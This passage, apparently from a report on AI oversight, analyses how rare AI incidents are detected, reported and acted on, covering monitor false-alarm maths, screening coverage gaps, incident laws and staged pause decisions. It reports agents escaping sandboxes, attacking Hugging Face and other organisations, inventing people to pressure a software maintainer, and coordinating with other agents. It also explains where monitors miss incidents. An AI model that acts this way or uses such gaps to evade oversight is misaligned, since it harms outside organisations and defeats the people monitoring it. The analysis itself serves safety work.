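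### A model of threshold crossings

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to connect tipping points with the probability of extreme losses. In this model, α is a fluctuating quantity, such as the computing power given to a system or the intensity of attacks on it. Below a critical value, α_c, the system is safe and the loss Y is zero. Above it, the system moves to a new state and causes a loss that depends on α. Since losses occur only above the critical value, for any positive loss y,

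P(Y > y) ≤ P(α ≥ α_c)

Keeping α well below α_c therefore limits the probability of every loss at once, even if nobody knows how large the losses would be. A small rise in the average of α can make a crossing much more likely. If α is normally distributed with an average four standard deviations below α_c, the probability of a crossing is about one in 32,000. If the average rises by one standard deviation, the probability becomes one in 740.

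Perrier goes further and assumes that

P(Y > y) = P(α ≥ α_c + η(y))

where the extra distance η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows. The probability of an enormous loss would then be practically the same as the probability of crossing at all. But this is true only if every crossing, however slight, causes a practically unlimited loss. The paper's own worked example behaves differently. It describes the system by V(x) = x³ − αx, whose stable state is x = √(α/3). This state starts at zero when α crosses the threshold (here also zero) and grows steadily from there. If the loss is x², a loss of y requires α to reach 3y. The extra distance η(y) therefore grows with the loss instead of shrinking, and an enormous loss may be far less likely than a crossing.

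The simple inequality still holds despite this problem, but using it requires knowing what α is and its critical value. Perrier does not specify α and offers no data. For AI, nobody has identified a single measurable quantity that separates safe systems from catastrophic ones.

### The case that warnings won't help

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, and they doubt that warnings will prevent this. They give their reasons in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

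One reason warning signs may not come in time is that a partly dangerous AI may not cause a smaller disaster first. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. A weak AI's attempts to escape will fail, and people can dismiss them as rare, artificial or a kind of role-play. Each slightly more competent attempt then seems familiar, until one succeeds. A superintelligence would not make a clumsy first attempt that alerts its opponents.

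A serious accident with a weaker AI might still alarm the public, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend itself. They compare this with the COVID pandemic, after which governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though a laboratory leak remained a possible cause.

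They also argue that a measurement is little use without a theory to interpret it. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers could trace the probable causes and redesign the spacecraft. AI developers cannot trace a model's misbehaviour in the same detail, so they retrain the model until the misbehaviour becomes rare. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, on the same website as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI developers to OceanGate, whose sensors recorded the damage to *Titan*'s hull before it collapsed. OceanGate had fired its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, after he warned in January 2018 that monitoring was not enough because the hull could fail within milliseconds.

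The best reply to the claim that no warning will come is that a model may be able to attack a company's computers long before it can reliably tell a test from real life or hide what it has done. Some attempts should then fail visibly, and in 2026 models did attack real organisations and left records that investigators could read. The Institute for Security and Technology also expects loss of control to emerge gradually. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that current models sometimes mistake tests for reality, but they think the period when models make this mistake is already ending, and the growing share of tests that models recognise supports their view. There is therefore good reason to expect warnings from today's models, but much less reason to expect them from models that are better at hiding what they do.

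The *Titan* disaster is also weaker evidence for their view of theory than it seems. OceanGate could have stopped diving when the strain readings changed, without knowing exactly why, and AI developers could likewise stop without a full explanation. Developers need theory when they want to start again, because they have to know whether they have fixed the cause or only removed the warning sign.

The sandbox results fit both views. Anthropic noticed a dangerous tendency, built a test for it and released later models that showed it far less often, which is how a warning is supposed to work. But a year earlier, Yudkowsky and Soares had described almost the same sequence as a failure to learn, arguing that retraining pushes bad behaviour into fringe cases without anyone understanding it. A rate of 3.1% can't settle which description is right, though tests in unfamiliar situations and evidence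 from real use would help. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that testing before release is still necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. It wants developers to release models in stages, monitor them continuously and renew their authorisation regularly.

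## How are a few serious incidents found among millions of records?

Continuous monitoring of AI agents produces far more records than people can read, so a developer has to use software to select which ones people see. When serious incidents are very rare, almost everything the software flags will be harmless, even if it is very accurate.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one record in a million contains a serious incident, and a detector flags 99% of true incidents (its sensitivity) and 1% of harmless records (its false alarm rate). In a million records, it will almost certainly flag the one true incident, along with about 10,000 harmless records. Each flagged record therefore has roughly a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an incident.

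Dividing the sensitivity by the false alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a flag is for a true incident than for a harmless record. Here it is 99. By Bayes' rule,

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The flag raises the odds of an incident from 1:1,000,000 to about 1:10,100. That is a large increase, but a flagged record is still unlikely to be an incident because the base rate (how common incidents are before any flag) is so low.

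Raising sensitivity to 100% would hardly help, because the false alarms come from harmless records. The table keeps sensitivity at 99% and varies only the false alarm rate.

| False alarm rate | False alarms in a million records | Chance that a flagged record is a true incident |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 50% |

A developer can usually reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the detector flags a record, but the detector will then miss more incidents. How much evidence to require depends on how serious the consequences of each kind of error are.

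### Screening twice

Even the poor detector in the first row is useful, because it reduces a million records to 10,000, which a slower and more expensive detector can check. Suppose the second detector catches 95% of the incidents it receives and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless records. It would leave about ten false alarms and, most likely, the true incident. A person can read these records in an afternoon.

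If the careful check takes 100 times as much work as the quick one, running it on all one million records would take as much work as 100 million quick checks. Running the quick check on every record, and the careful check only on the 10,000 it flags, takes as much as two million.

The price is a lower sensitivity. An incident reaches a person only if both detectors flag it, so their sensitivities multiply:

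0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 94%

The second detector checks only the records that the first one flags, so if the first catches only 80% of incidents, the whole process can't catch more than 80%, however good the later checks are. It therefore makes sense to set the first detector loosely and accept many false alarms from it.

Both figures for the second detector have to be measured on records that the first one flagged. The harmless records in that group are the suspicious-looking ones, so a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary records might wrongly flag 2% of these. That would leave 200 false alarms instead of ten.

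Real systems can have more stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers of monitoring for the company's internal agents, followed by a human response. The layers are, in order, probes of a model's internal activity, an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. If each layer passed on 95% of the true incidents it received and discarded the rest, only about 81% would reach a person.

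### Anthropic's search

In a July 2026 review, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Claude attacked real organisations in six of these runs, which made up three incidents.

To save time, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some. The company discovered the missing ones in August while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation by METR. They contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems in January. This incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months and brought the total to seven runs.

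A better detector would not have found the fourth incident in July, because nobody had given the detector those transcripts. The calculation for the two screens therefore needs another factor:

share of incidents found = coverage × first sensitivity × second sensitivity

Coverage is the share of incidents whose records are searched. If coverage is 75%, even two perfect detectors would miss a quarter of the incidents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside testers found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's monitoring.

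Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The first stage discarded 98% of the transcripts. If all seven known runs were among those it kept, their frequency rose from one in 69 million transcripts to one in 1.3 million. A second stage with a 1% false alarm rate would have produced 92,000 false alarms. To leave fewer than 100 for people to read, it would have needed a false alarm rate of about one in 92,000.

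The wider search found the same four incidents that were already known, which is some evidence that few others remain. But a search with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still find all four 5% of the time, and it would be more likely than not to miss a fifth.

The four incidents are also too similar to be a good test of the search. All of them happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, with the same kind of mistaken internet connection. A search that reliably finds incidents like these may still miss other kinds. For example, the first stage would probably have missed an agent that damaged Anthropic's own files without leaving any sign of internet access.

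The same shortage of examples affects tests of monitors. Anthropic checked whether its safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. Claude Fable 5's filters would have blocked all three, and the filters in the automatic mode of Anthropic's coding tool would have blocked two. By the same reasoning as before, blocking three out of three is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 37%, and blocking two out of three is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 14%.

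### What counts as exposure?

The UK's AISI found the same kind of behaviour far more often. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models in July 2026. In ten of these runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that only human vigilance had prevented harm in several cases.

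The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI did not discover the problem until 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected an unusual transfer of data. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Staff then reviewed every run with automated scans and expert reading, which was feasible because there were only 122.

The table compares these results with Anthropic's.

| Runs in which an agent acted against outsiders | Number | Exposure | Rate |
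|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models, first Anthropic search | 6 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Claude models, wider Anthropic search | 7 | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |
| Claude Mythos 5 at AISI | 9 | 43 runs | 1 in 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | 1 | 35 runs | 1 in 35 |
| Five other models at AISI | 0 | 44 runs | none seen |

The first two rates describe almost the same events but differ by a factor of about 2,900, because Anthropic's wider search added one run to the count and hundreds of millions of transcripts to the exposure. The model probably had no opportunity to attack anyone in most of the added transcripts, so those transcripts should not count as exposure. The wider total also includes logs from subagents, which do part of a task for another agent, so a single run can count more than once.

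AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, disabled the developers' safety filters and set a hard task, which a mistake in some of the prompts made look impossible. The one-in-five estimate applies to those conditions and is of little use for predicting what Mythos 5 will do when a customer asks it to fix a spreadsheet. Nor does Anthropic's figure of one in 69 million help much in predicting what would happen if someone repeated AISI's test.

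The incidents disclosed that summer also differed in how the AI systems gained outside access. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their sandbox, mistakes connected Anthropic's and Meta's models to the internet, and AISI granted access deliberately. An analyst would need a separate measure of exposure to estimate the probability of each of these three kinds of incident.

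The AISI figures are also imprecise. If the 43 runs were independent, the true rate for Mythos 5 would probably be between 11% and 35%. But one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. That run made misbehaviour in others more likely, so the real uncertainty is wider. The zero rate for the other five models is weak evidence that they are safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, since by the rule of three, their true rate could be as high as 7%.

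The number of failures depends on what counts as one failure. AISI counted ten runs and 19 actions, but most of the actions came from a single agent's sustained effort. Someone could reasonably report this as one, ten or 19 incidents.

### Auditing the records that nobody flagged

A developer that reads only flagged records will learn how many false alarms its screen produces, but not how many incidents it misses. To find out, it can check a random share, f, of the unflagged records. If this audit finds m incidents, the estimated number that the screen missed is

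m / f

With an audit of 5%, each incident found stands for about 20 missed incidents, including itself.

Suppose a screen correctly flags 40 incidents, and a random audit of 5% of the unflagged records finds three more. The screen probably missed about 60, so the true total is about 100 and the screen's sensitivity is about 40%. A developer without an audit would have reported 40. The estimate of 60 is rough because it depends on which records the audit sampled. Its typical error is √(m(1 − f))/f, or about 34, where m is the number of incidents the audit found and f is the fraction of unflagged records it sampled.

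An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret. If the screen missed M incidents, the audit will overlook all of them with probability (1 − f)^M. Setting the limit of plausibility at 5% again gives the largest number of missed incidents that a clean audit cannot rule out:

| Share of unflagged records checked | Missed incidents still plausible after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 1% | 298 |
| 5% | 58 |
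| 25% | 10 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 1 |

Random audits work well for measuring a screen's routine misses, but they are likely to overlook the single worst one. If exactly one disaster is among the unflagged records, a random audit of 5% of them has a 95% chance of missing it.

The work of checking unflagged records also grows quickly with their number. Anthropic's first stage left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. Checking 5% of them would have meant reviewing nearly 24 million, more than twice as many as the second stage reviewed. Checking a random 100,000 would take much less work, but if it found no incidents, there could still be up to about 14,000 missed ones by the rule of three.

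A developer can often do better by checking suspicious records at a higher rate. Suppose a screen leaves ten million records unflagged and the developer can check 500,000 of them. It could check 40% of the million that came closest to being flagged, and count each incident found there as 2.5 incidents. It could then check about 1% of the rest, and count each incident found there as 90. This is importance sampling again, applied to records instead of model outputs.

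The benefit depends on how many of the missed incidents are among the most suspicious million records. If 48 of 50 are, this plan cuts the typical error to about 16 incidents, from about 31 with a plain 5% audit. If only 40 are, it is no better than the plain audit, because the few incidents among the remaining records are weighted so heavily in the estimate.

Scaling up the count also multiplies the reviewer's mistakes. In a plain audit of 500,000 records, a reviewer that wrongly marks one harmless record in 100,000 would add about five false incidents, or about 100 after multiplying by 20. A person should therefore confirm each incident before the count is scaled up. If the reviewer is the same AI model that runs the second stage, the audit will measure what the first stage misses but repeat the second stage's mistakes.

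OpenAI says it evaluates its monitoring through audits of current internal traffic, red-teaming, and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Tests on recorded incidents can only cover problems that somebody has already noticed, but an audit of current traffic can reveal others. If the company samples the traffic at random and includes unflagged records, it can also estimate how common those problems are.

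### Pooling incidents across companies

One company may have too few serious incidents to learn much from, even if it finds them all. Suppose such an incident happens on average once in 100 million agent runs, and ten companies each make 100 million runs a year. Each company then averages one incident a year, but has a 37% chance of having none in a given year. A company that finds one incident in a year can conclude only that its yearly average is probably between 0.03 and 5.6. If the ten companies pool their records for the year and find ten incidents, the yearly average per company is probably between 0.5 and 1.8.

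This works only if the companies have similar incident rates, use the same definitions and look equally hard for incidents. Suppose company A has ten incidents, detects eight and reports all eight. Company B has 40, detects four and reports two. A would look four times as dangerous as B in the public record, even though B had four times as many incidents.

One company's report can also lead others to search. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test and attacked another company. Nine days later, Anthropic published its first three incidents and encouraged other AI developers to review their own tests. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers quickly found similar cases that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. At least one of the incidents dated from January, so the cluster of announcements that summer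 does not necessarily mean that the danger had suddenly increased.

Nuclear regulators can estimate accident rates from near misses partly because every plant must report them by law. For AI, much of the public evidence has come from companies that chose to disclose it. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would report concerning behaviour and gave six examples from the previous six months. These examples are useful evidence that such behaviour happens, but they can't show how often, because OpenAI selected them.

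### The Hugging Face incident

The attack OpenAI disclosed in July targeted Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off their usual safety filters. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their sandbox to the outside world. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in.

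The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped it days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part. The agents shared a test, a flaw and a plan, so their actions do not count as 700 independent failures.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of the most advanced AI models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official at that office, said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold".

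The reason lies in the definition. As Goodwin (2025), a law firm, summarises it, the term covers:

- access to a model's parameters, or theft or alteration of them, that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

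An analysis for the California Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Nobody died or was injured in the attack on Hugging Face, and there is no sign of damage on that scale. Deception is the remaining ground on which the attack could count under the law, but KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

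California's threshold therefore covers mainly accidents and excludes most of the events a regulator could learn from before a disaster, which are called precursors in nuclear safety. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta also fell outside the law, as did an attack on a German website in May that Reuters later linked to OpenAI's agents.

A narrow threshold also makes it hard to interpret an absence of reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. If almost no incidents qualify, companies that obey the law and companies that ignore it will both report nothing. A year without reports is about equally likely in either case, so it provides little evidence of safety or concealment.

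In its defence, the state says the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Some limit is reasonable, because officials face the same screening problem as developers. If companies had to report every attempt by an agent to reach outside its sandbox, officials would have to find the important reports among thousands of trivial ones. But attacks on real companies' systems are serious, and they are rare enough that including them would add few reports.

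### What the laws require

A developer in California must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also submit reports. The law, published by Counsel Stack, exempts all of these reports from public records requests. However, from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary every year.

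An incident report has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law does not require the report to include exposure, so readers of the yearly summary may be unable to calculate incident rates from its counts.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months by default, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. They could cover dangers that have not yet caused a reportable incident, but they depend on the company's judgement of its own risk.

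New York and Illinois have also passed laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act requires safety protocols, testing, regular audits and reporting, and creates an agency to monitor incidents and enforce the law. Matias and Zhang consider it an important step but object that it covers models based on the money and computing power used to train them. A cheaper model that controls bank accounts or other software may need closer monitoring than an expensive one that only answers questions.

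The European Union also has reporting rules, and OpenAI notified EU authorities about the attack on Hugging Face. But according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. EU officials could therefore know about a flaw that other developers have not yet discovered.

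### Proposals for better reporting

GovAI, a research organisation, makes seven recommendations. Two of them would require companies to also report near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Together, these two changes would cover the events at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all of which happened in tests.

GovAI also wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the Hugging Face attack, but only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. These limits excluded most of what an analyst would need to estimate how likely the company's safeguards were to fail again.

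Two further recommendations are to require developers to preserve specified data and to develop more reliable ways to tell whose agent carried out an attack. Anthropic could find a January incident when it searched in August only because it still had the transcripts. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked but could not report the attack as an OpenAI incident until someone established where the agents came from.

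GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. These would protect companies from some of the consequences of what they disclose, much as aviation protects pilots. Finally, it recommends that developers plan how to fix each failure, that regulators check that they have done so, and that the lessons be shared across the whole industry.

After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, says that California needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

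Even much better reporting by developers would leave out many open-weight models, because developers cannot see what happens when other people run them. Matias and Zhang therefore want the whole supply chain to report, including the businesses that build and run agents. They also point out that there are no agreed standards for what an AI incident is or how to analyse one afterwards. Until there are, one company may report 700 agents as a single incident while another reports each run separately, so their combined total would be meaningless.

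## When should a warning trigger action?

Serious incidents are so rare that even an excellent monitor mostly raises false alarms. A developer who acts on every alarm may therefore stop work hundreds of times for nothing, but waiting for near certainty means almost never acting in time. The right choice depends on the downsides of acting and how much harm it would prevent.

### The cost-loss rule

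Suppose that acting costs C whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a loss of L if it is. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. A developer who acts pays C, while one who does nothing has an expected loss (each possible loss multiplied by its probability) of pL. Acting is the cheaper choice when

p > C/L

Meteorologists use the same rule to work out when a frost forecast should lead a fruit grower to heat an orchard.

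Suppose a company can halt its AI agents for a day at a cost of 1 unit, and halting them in time would prevent a disaster that costs 10,000 units. It should halt them whenever the probability of a disaster that day exceeds one in 10,000.

With Bayes' rule, the company can work out how strong an alarm has to be. The threshold probability C/L corresponds to odds of C/(L − C), so

likelihood ratio needed = [C/(L − C)] / [base rate/(1 − base rate)]

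If the base rate is one disaster in 100,000 days, an alarm needs a likelihood ratio of about 10 to justify halting the company's agents. A monitor with a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% has a ratio of 90. Its alarm raises the probability of a disaster from one in 100,000 to about 90 in 100,000, which is nine times the threshold of about 10 in 100,000. The company should therefore halt its agents, even though more than 99.9% of these alarms are false.

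In 100,000 days, the company can expect about 1,000 false alarms and one real danger. Responding to every alarm costs about 1,000 units and prevents, on average, 9,000 units of a 10,000-unit loss. If the false alarm rate were 10% instead, the ratio would be 9, and an alarm would leave the probability of danger just below the threshold for responding, so the company should ignore it unless it had other evidence of danger.

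### What a monitor is worth

The same quantities give the value of the monitor. If π is the base rate, r the sensitivity and f the false alarm rate, a company that acts on every alarm has an expected daily loss of

π(1 − r)L + [πr + (1 − π)f]C

The first term is the loss from missed dangers and the second is the cost of responding to alarms. In the example, each is about 0.01, for a total of 0.02. Without a monitor, the company's best choice is to let the agents run, at an expected loss of 0.10 a day, because halting them every day would cost 1. The monitor therefore saves 0.08 a day, which is the most the company should pay for it. Decision theorists call this saving the value of information. The value is zero when no possible signal would change the decision, as with the monitor whose false alarm rate is 10%.

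A buyer can also use the formula to choose between two monitors, for example when monitor B catches more dangers than monitor A but raises five times as many false alarms.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 99% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 5% |
| Expected daily loss if L = 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.051 |
| Expected daily loss if L = 100,000 | 0.110 | 0.060 |

Monitor A is better for the smaller disaster and monitor B for the larger one, and the two break even at a loss of about 44,000. A has the higher likelihood ratio in both cases (90 versus about 20), so a company that ranks monitors by that ratio, or by any other measure of accuracy alone, can buy the wrong one.

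Monitoring can be expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's system for monitoring models in training and testing uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Whether that is worth the expense depends on π and L, which nobody knows well for AI disasters.

### Evidence that accumulates

One agent's attempt to open a forbidden file may not justify any action, but a week of unusually frequent attempts might. If the observations are independent, an analyst can combine the evidence by multiplying their likelihood ratios or adding the logarithms. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out when someone who combines evidence this way should stop collecting it and decide.

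Suppose a company's agents normally make two such attempts a day, and the company fears that a new model makes four. If attempts occur independently, a day with x attempts adds this score to the evidence for the higher rate:

x ln(4/2) − (4 − 2) = 0.69x − 2

A day with two attempts scores −0.61 and a day with six scores +2.16. Wald's sequential test keeps a running total and stops when the total reaches one of two limits:

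- at ln[(1 − β)/α] or above, conclude that the rate has doubled;
- at ln[β/(1 − α)] or below, conclude that it hasn't.

Here α is the accepted chance of a false alarm and β is the accepted chance of missing a real increase. With α = 1% and β = 10%, the limits are 4.50 and −2.29. The upper limit is the logarithm of 90, so reaching it is evidence as strong as an alarm from the monitor in the first example.

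By Wald's approximations, the test takes about five days on average if the rate has doubled and four if it hasn't. In practice it takes about a day longer, because the total usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would take ten days.

Wald's test assumes that the rate was either normal or high from the start. An operator watching a system for months has a different problem, because the rate may change at any time and the earlier, uneventful days then count against the alarm. The CUSUM chart, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for factory inspection, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero:

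new total = max(0, old total + today's score)

The operator raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold, h. In the following run, the true rate doubles on day 4 and h is 4.

| Day | Attempts | Score | Wald's total | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.61 | −0.61 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | +0.08 | −0.53 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.31 | −1.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | +0.77 | −1.07 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 5 | +1.47 | 0.40 | 2.24 |
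| 6 | 3 | +0.08 | 0.48 | 2.32 |
| 7 | 6 | +2.16 | 2.64 | 4.48 (alarm) |

The chart raises an alarm on the fourth day after the change, while Wald's total is still far from its upper limit. No single day is extraordinary, since even at the normal rate, six or more attempts would occur on about one day in 60.

A higher h gives fewer false alarms but a slower response. The average time between false alarms is at least e^h days, and the average delay is roughly h/0.77 days, where 0.77 is the average daily score once the rate has doubled.

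| Alarm height (h) | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a real change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | At least 55 days | About 5 days |
| 6 | At least 403 days | About 8 days |
| 8 | At least 2,981 days | About 10 days |

Raising h by 2 makes false alarms about seven times rarer but delays detection by two or three days. Whether this is worthwhile again depends on the losses from false alarms and from delay. Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit, and a dangerous change happens once in 1,000 days and causes a loss of 10 units a day until someone notices it. Using the approximations in the table, the total loss is lowest at an h of about 4.3. If the dangerous change causes a loss of 100 units a day, the best h falls to about 2, and the operator should accept a false alarm every week or so.

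The operator has to adjust the expected count for exposure, or the chart will raise an alarm when only the number of agent runs has grown. One strange prompt that spreads among users can also produce a burst of related attempts, which the operator may mistake for independent evidence if relying on the chart alone. A chart that needs several days of data can't give timely warning of a danger that develops in an afternoon.

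### Alarm fatigue

The cost-loss rule assumes that people respond to the thousandth alarm as promptly as to the first. In the first example, someone on duty every day for 40 years would answer about 146 alarms and have only a 12% chance of ever answering a real one. That person could understandably stop taking the alarms seriously.

If staff ignore half the alarms at random, the monitor's saving falls by half, from 0.08 to 0.04 a day. Alarm fatigue can also change which of two monitors is better. When the loss is 100,000, monitor B saves about 0.94 a day and monitor A about 0.89. If B's extra alarms lead staff to ignore one in ten of its alarms, B saves less than A.

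Planted alarms can keep staff in practice and reveal how many they miss. Another remedy is to require staff to justify not acting. OpenAI adopted such a rule in August 2026. When its monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, responders can no longer let an alarm lapse by ignoring it, though a tired responder can still declare it false too readily.

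### Staged responses

A company usually has more choices than stopping everything or doing nothing. If a response costs C and prevents a share e of the loss, its total expected cost is C + (1 − e)pL, and the company should choose the response with the lowest total. Suppose that cutting off the agents' internet access costs 0.1 and prevents 60% of a 10,000-unit loss:

| Response | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Best when p is |
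|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 0% | below 1 in 60,000 |
| Restrict internet access | 0.1 | 60% | between 1 in 60,000 and 1 in 4,400 |
| Pause | 1 | 100% | above 1 in 4,400 |

The less disruptive restriction is worthwhile on much weaker evidence than a pause. Having that option also raises the threshold for pausing above the one in 10,000 that applied when a pause was the only option, because a restriction already removes most of the risk. The alarm that raised p to 9 in 10,000 still justifies a pause, while the weaker one that raised it to 9 in 100,000 now justifies a restriction.

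*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged scheme from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. As a model approaches a "yellow line", its developer adds protection and oversight before going further. If the model crosses a "red line", its development or release can be restricted.

A company can also investigate before deciding whether to pause. Suppose an investigation adds 0.05 to the loss, confirms 95% of real dangers and wrongly confirms 2% of false alarms. If the company pauses only after confirmation, its expected loss falls from 0.020 to 0.015 a day, and it pauses about once in 4,800 days instead of once in 100. These figures hold only if no harm occurs during the investigation. If more than about 6% of real dangers cause harm before the investigation ends, the company does better to pause at once.

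A developer can often pause work briefly while it investigates a warning, because a pause of a few hours is much less disruptive than one of several weeks. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company ran smaller ones to gather evidence.

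*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also responded in stages. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. By September most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still on hold pending manual review or better monitoring. The company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job.

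### Responses that come too late

A response may fail to prevent the whole loss because it starts too late. If it prevents a share e, acting is worthwhile only when

p > C/(eL)

After the alarm in the first example, with p at 9 in 10,000, a pause is worth its cost if it prevents more than 11% of the loss. The fraction it prevents, e, depends on whether the company can respond within the lead time.

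On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the alarm had the highest priority, that delay was five times as long as the August rule allowed.

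Suppose lead times average one hour and vary randomly, so that a response taking t hours comes in time with probability e^(−t), where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A response that took 2.8 hours, as this one did, would have only a 6% chance of coming in time. That is less than the 11% needed after the alarm in the first example, so a pause this slow would be justified only if a stronger alarm raised p above about 1 in 600. A response in 19 minutes would have a 73% chance.

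OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops the models if it breaks down. This design allows some needless stops to avoid a repeat of September's failure. Detection and deliberation come before those 35 seconds and now account for almost all of the response time. Making them much faster would probably mean letting software stop a run before a person has looked at the alarm.

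When harm can follow the first visible sign within seconds, no response to an alarm will be fast enough. The company then has to rely on precautions that are always in place, even though they burden it every day. In the example, a permanent barrier that prevented half of all disasters would be worth up to 0.05 a day. OpenAI now requires stronger barriers of this kind, designed so that one compromised program isn't enough to let a model reach the internet.

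### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The cost-loss rule assumes that a developer must make each decision immediately, but often they can wait and learn more. The option to wait matters most before an irreversible step.

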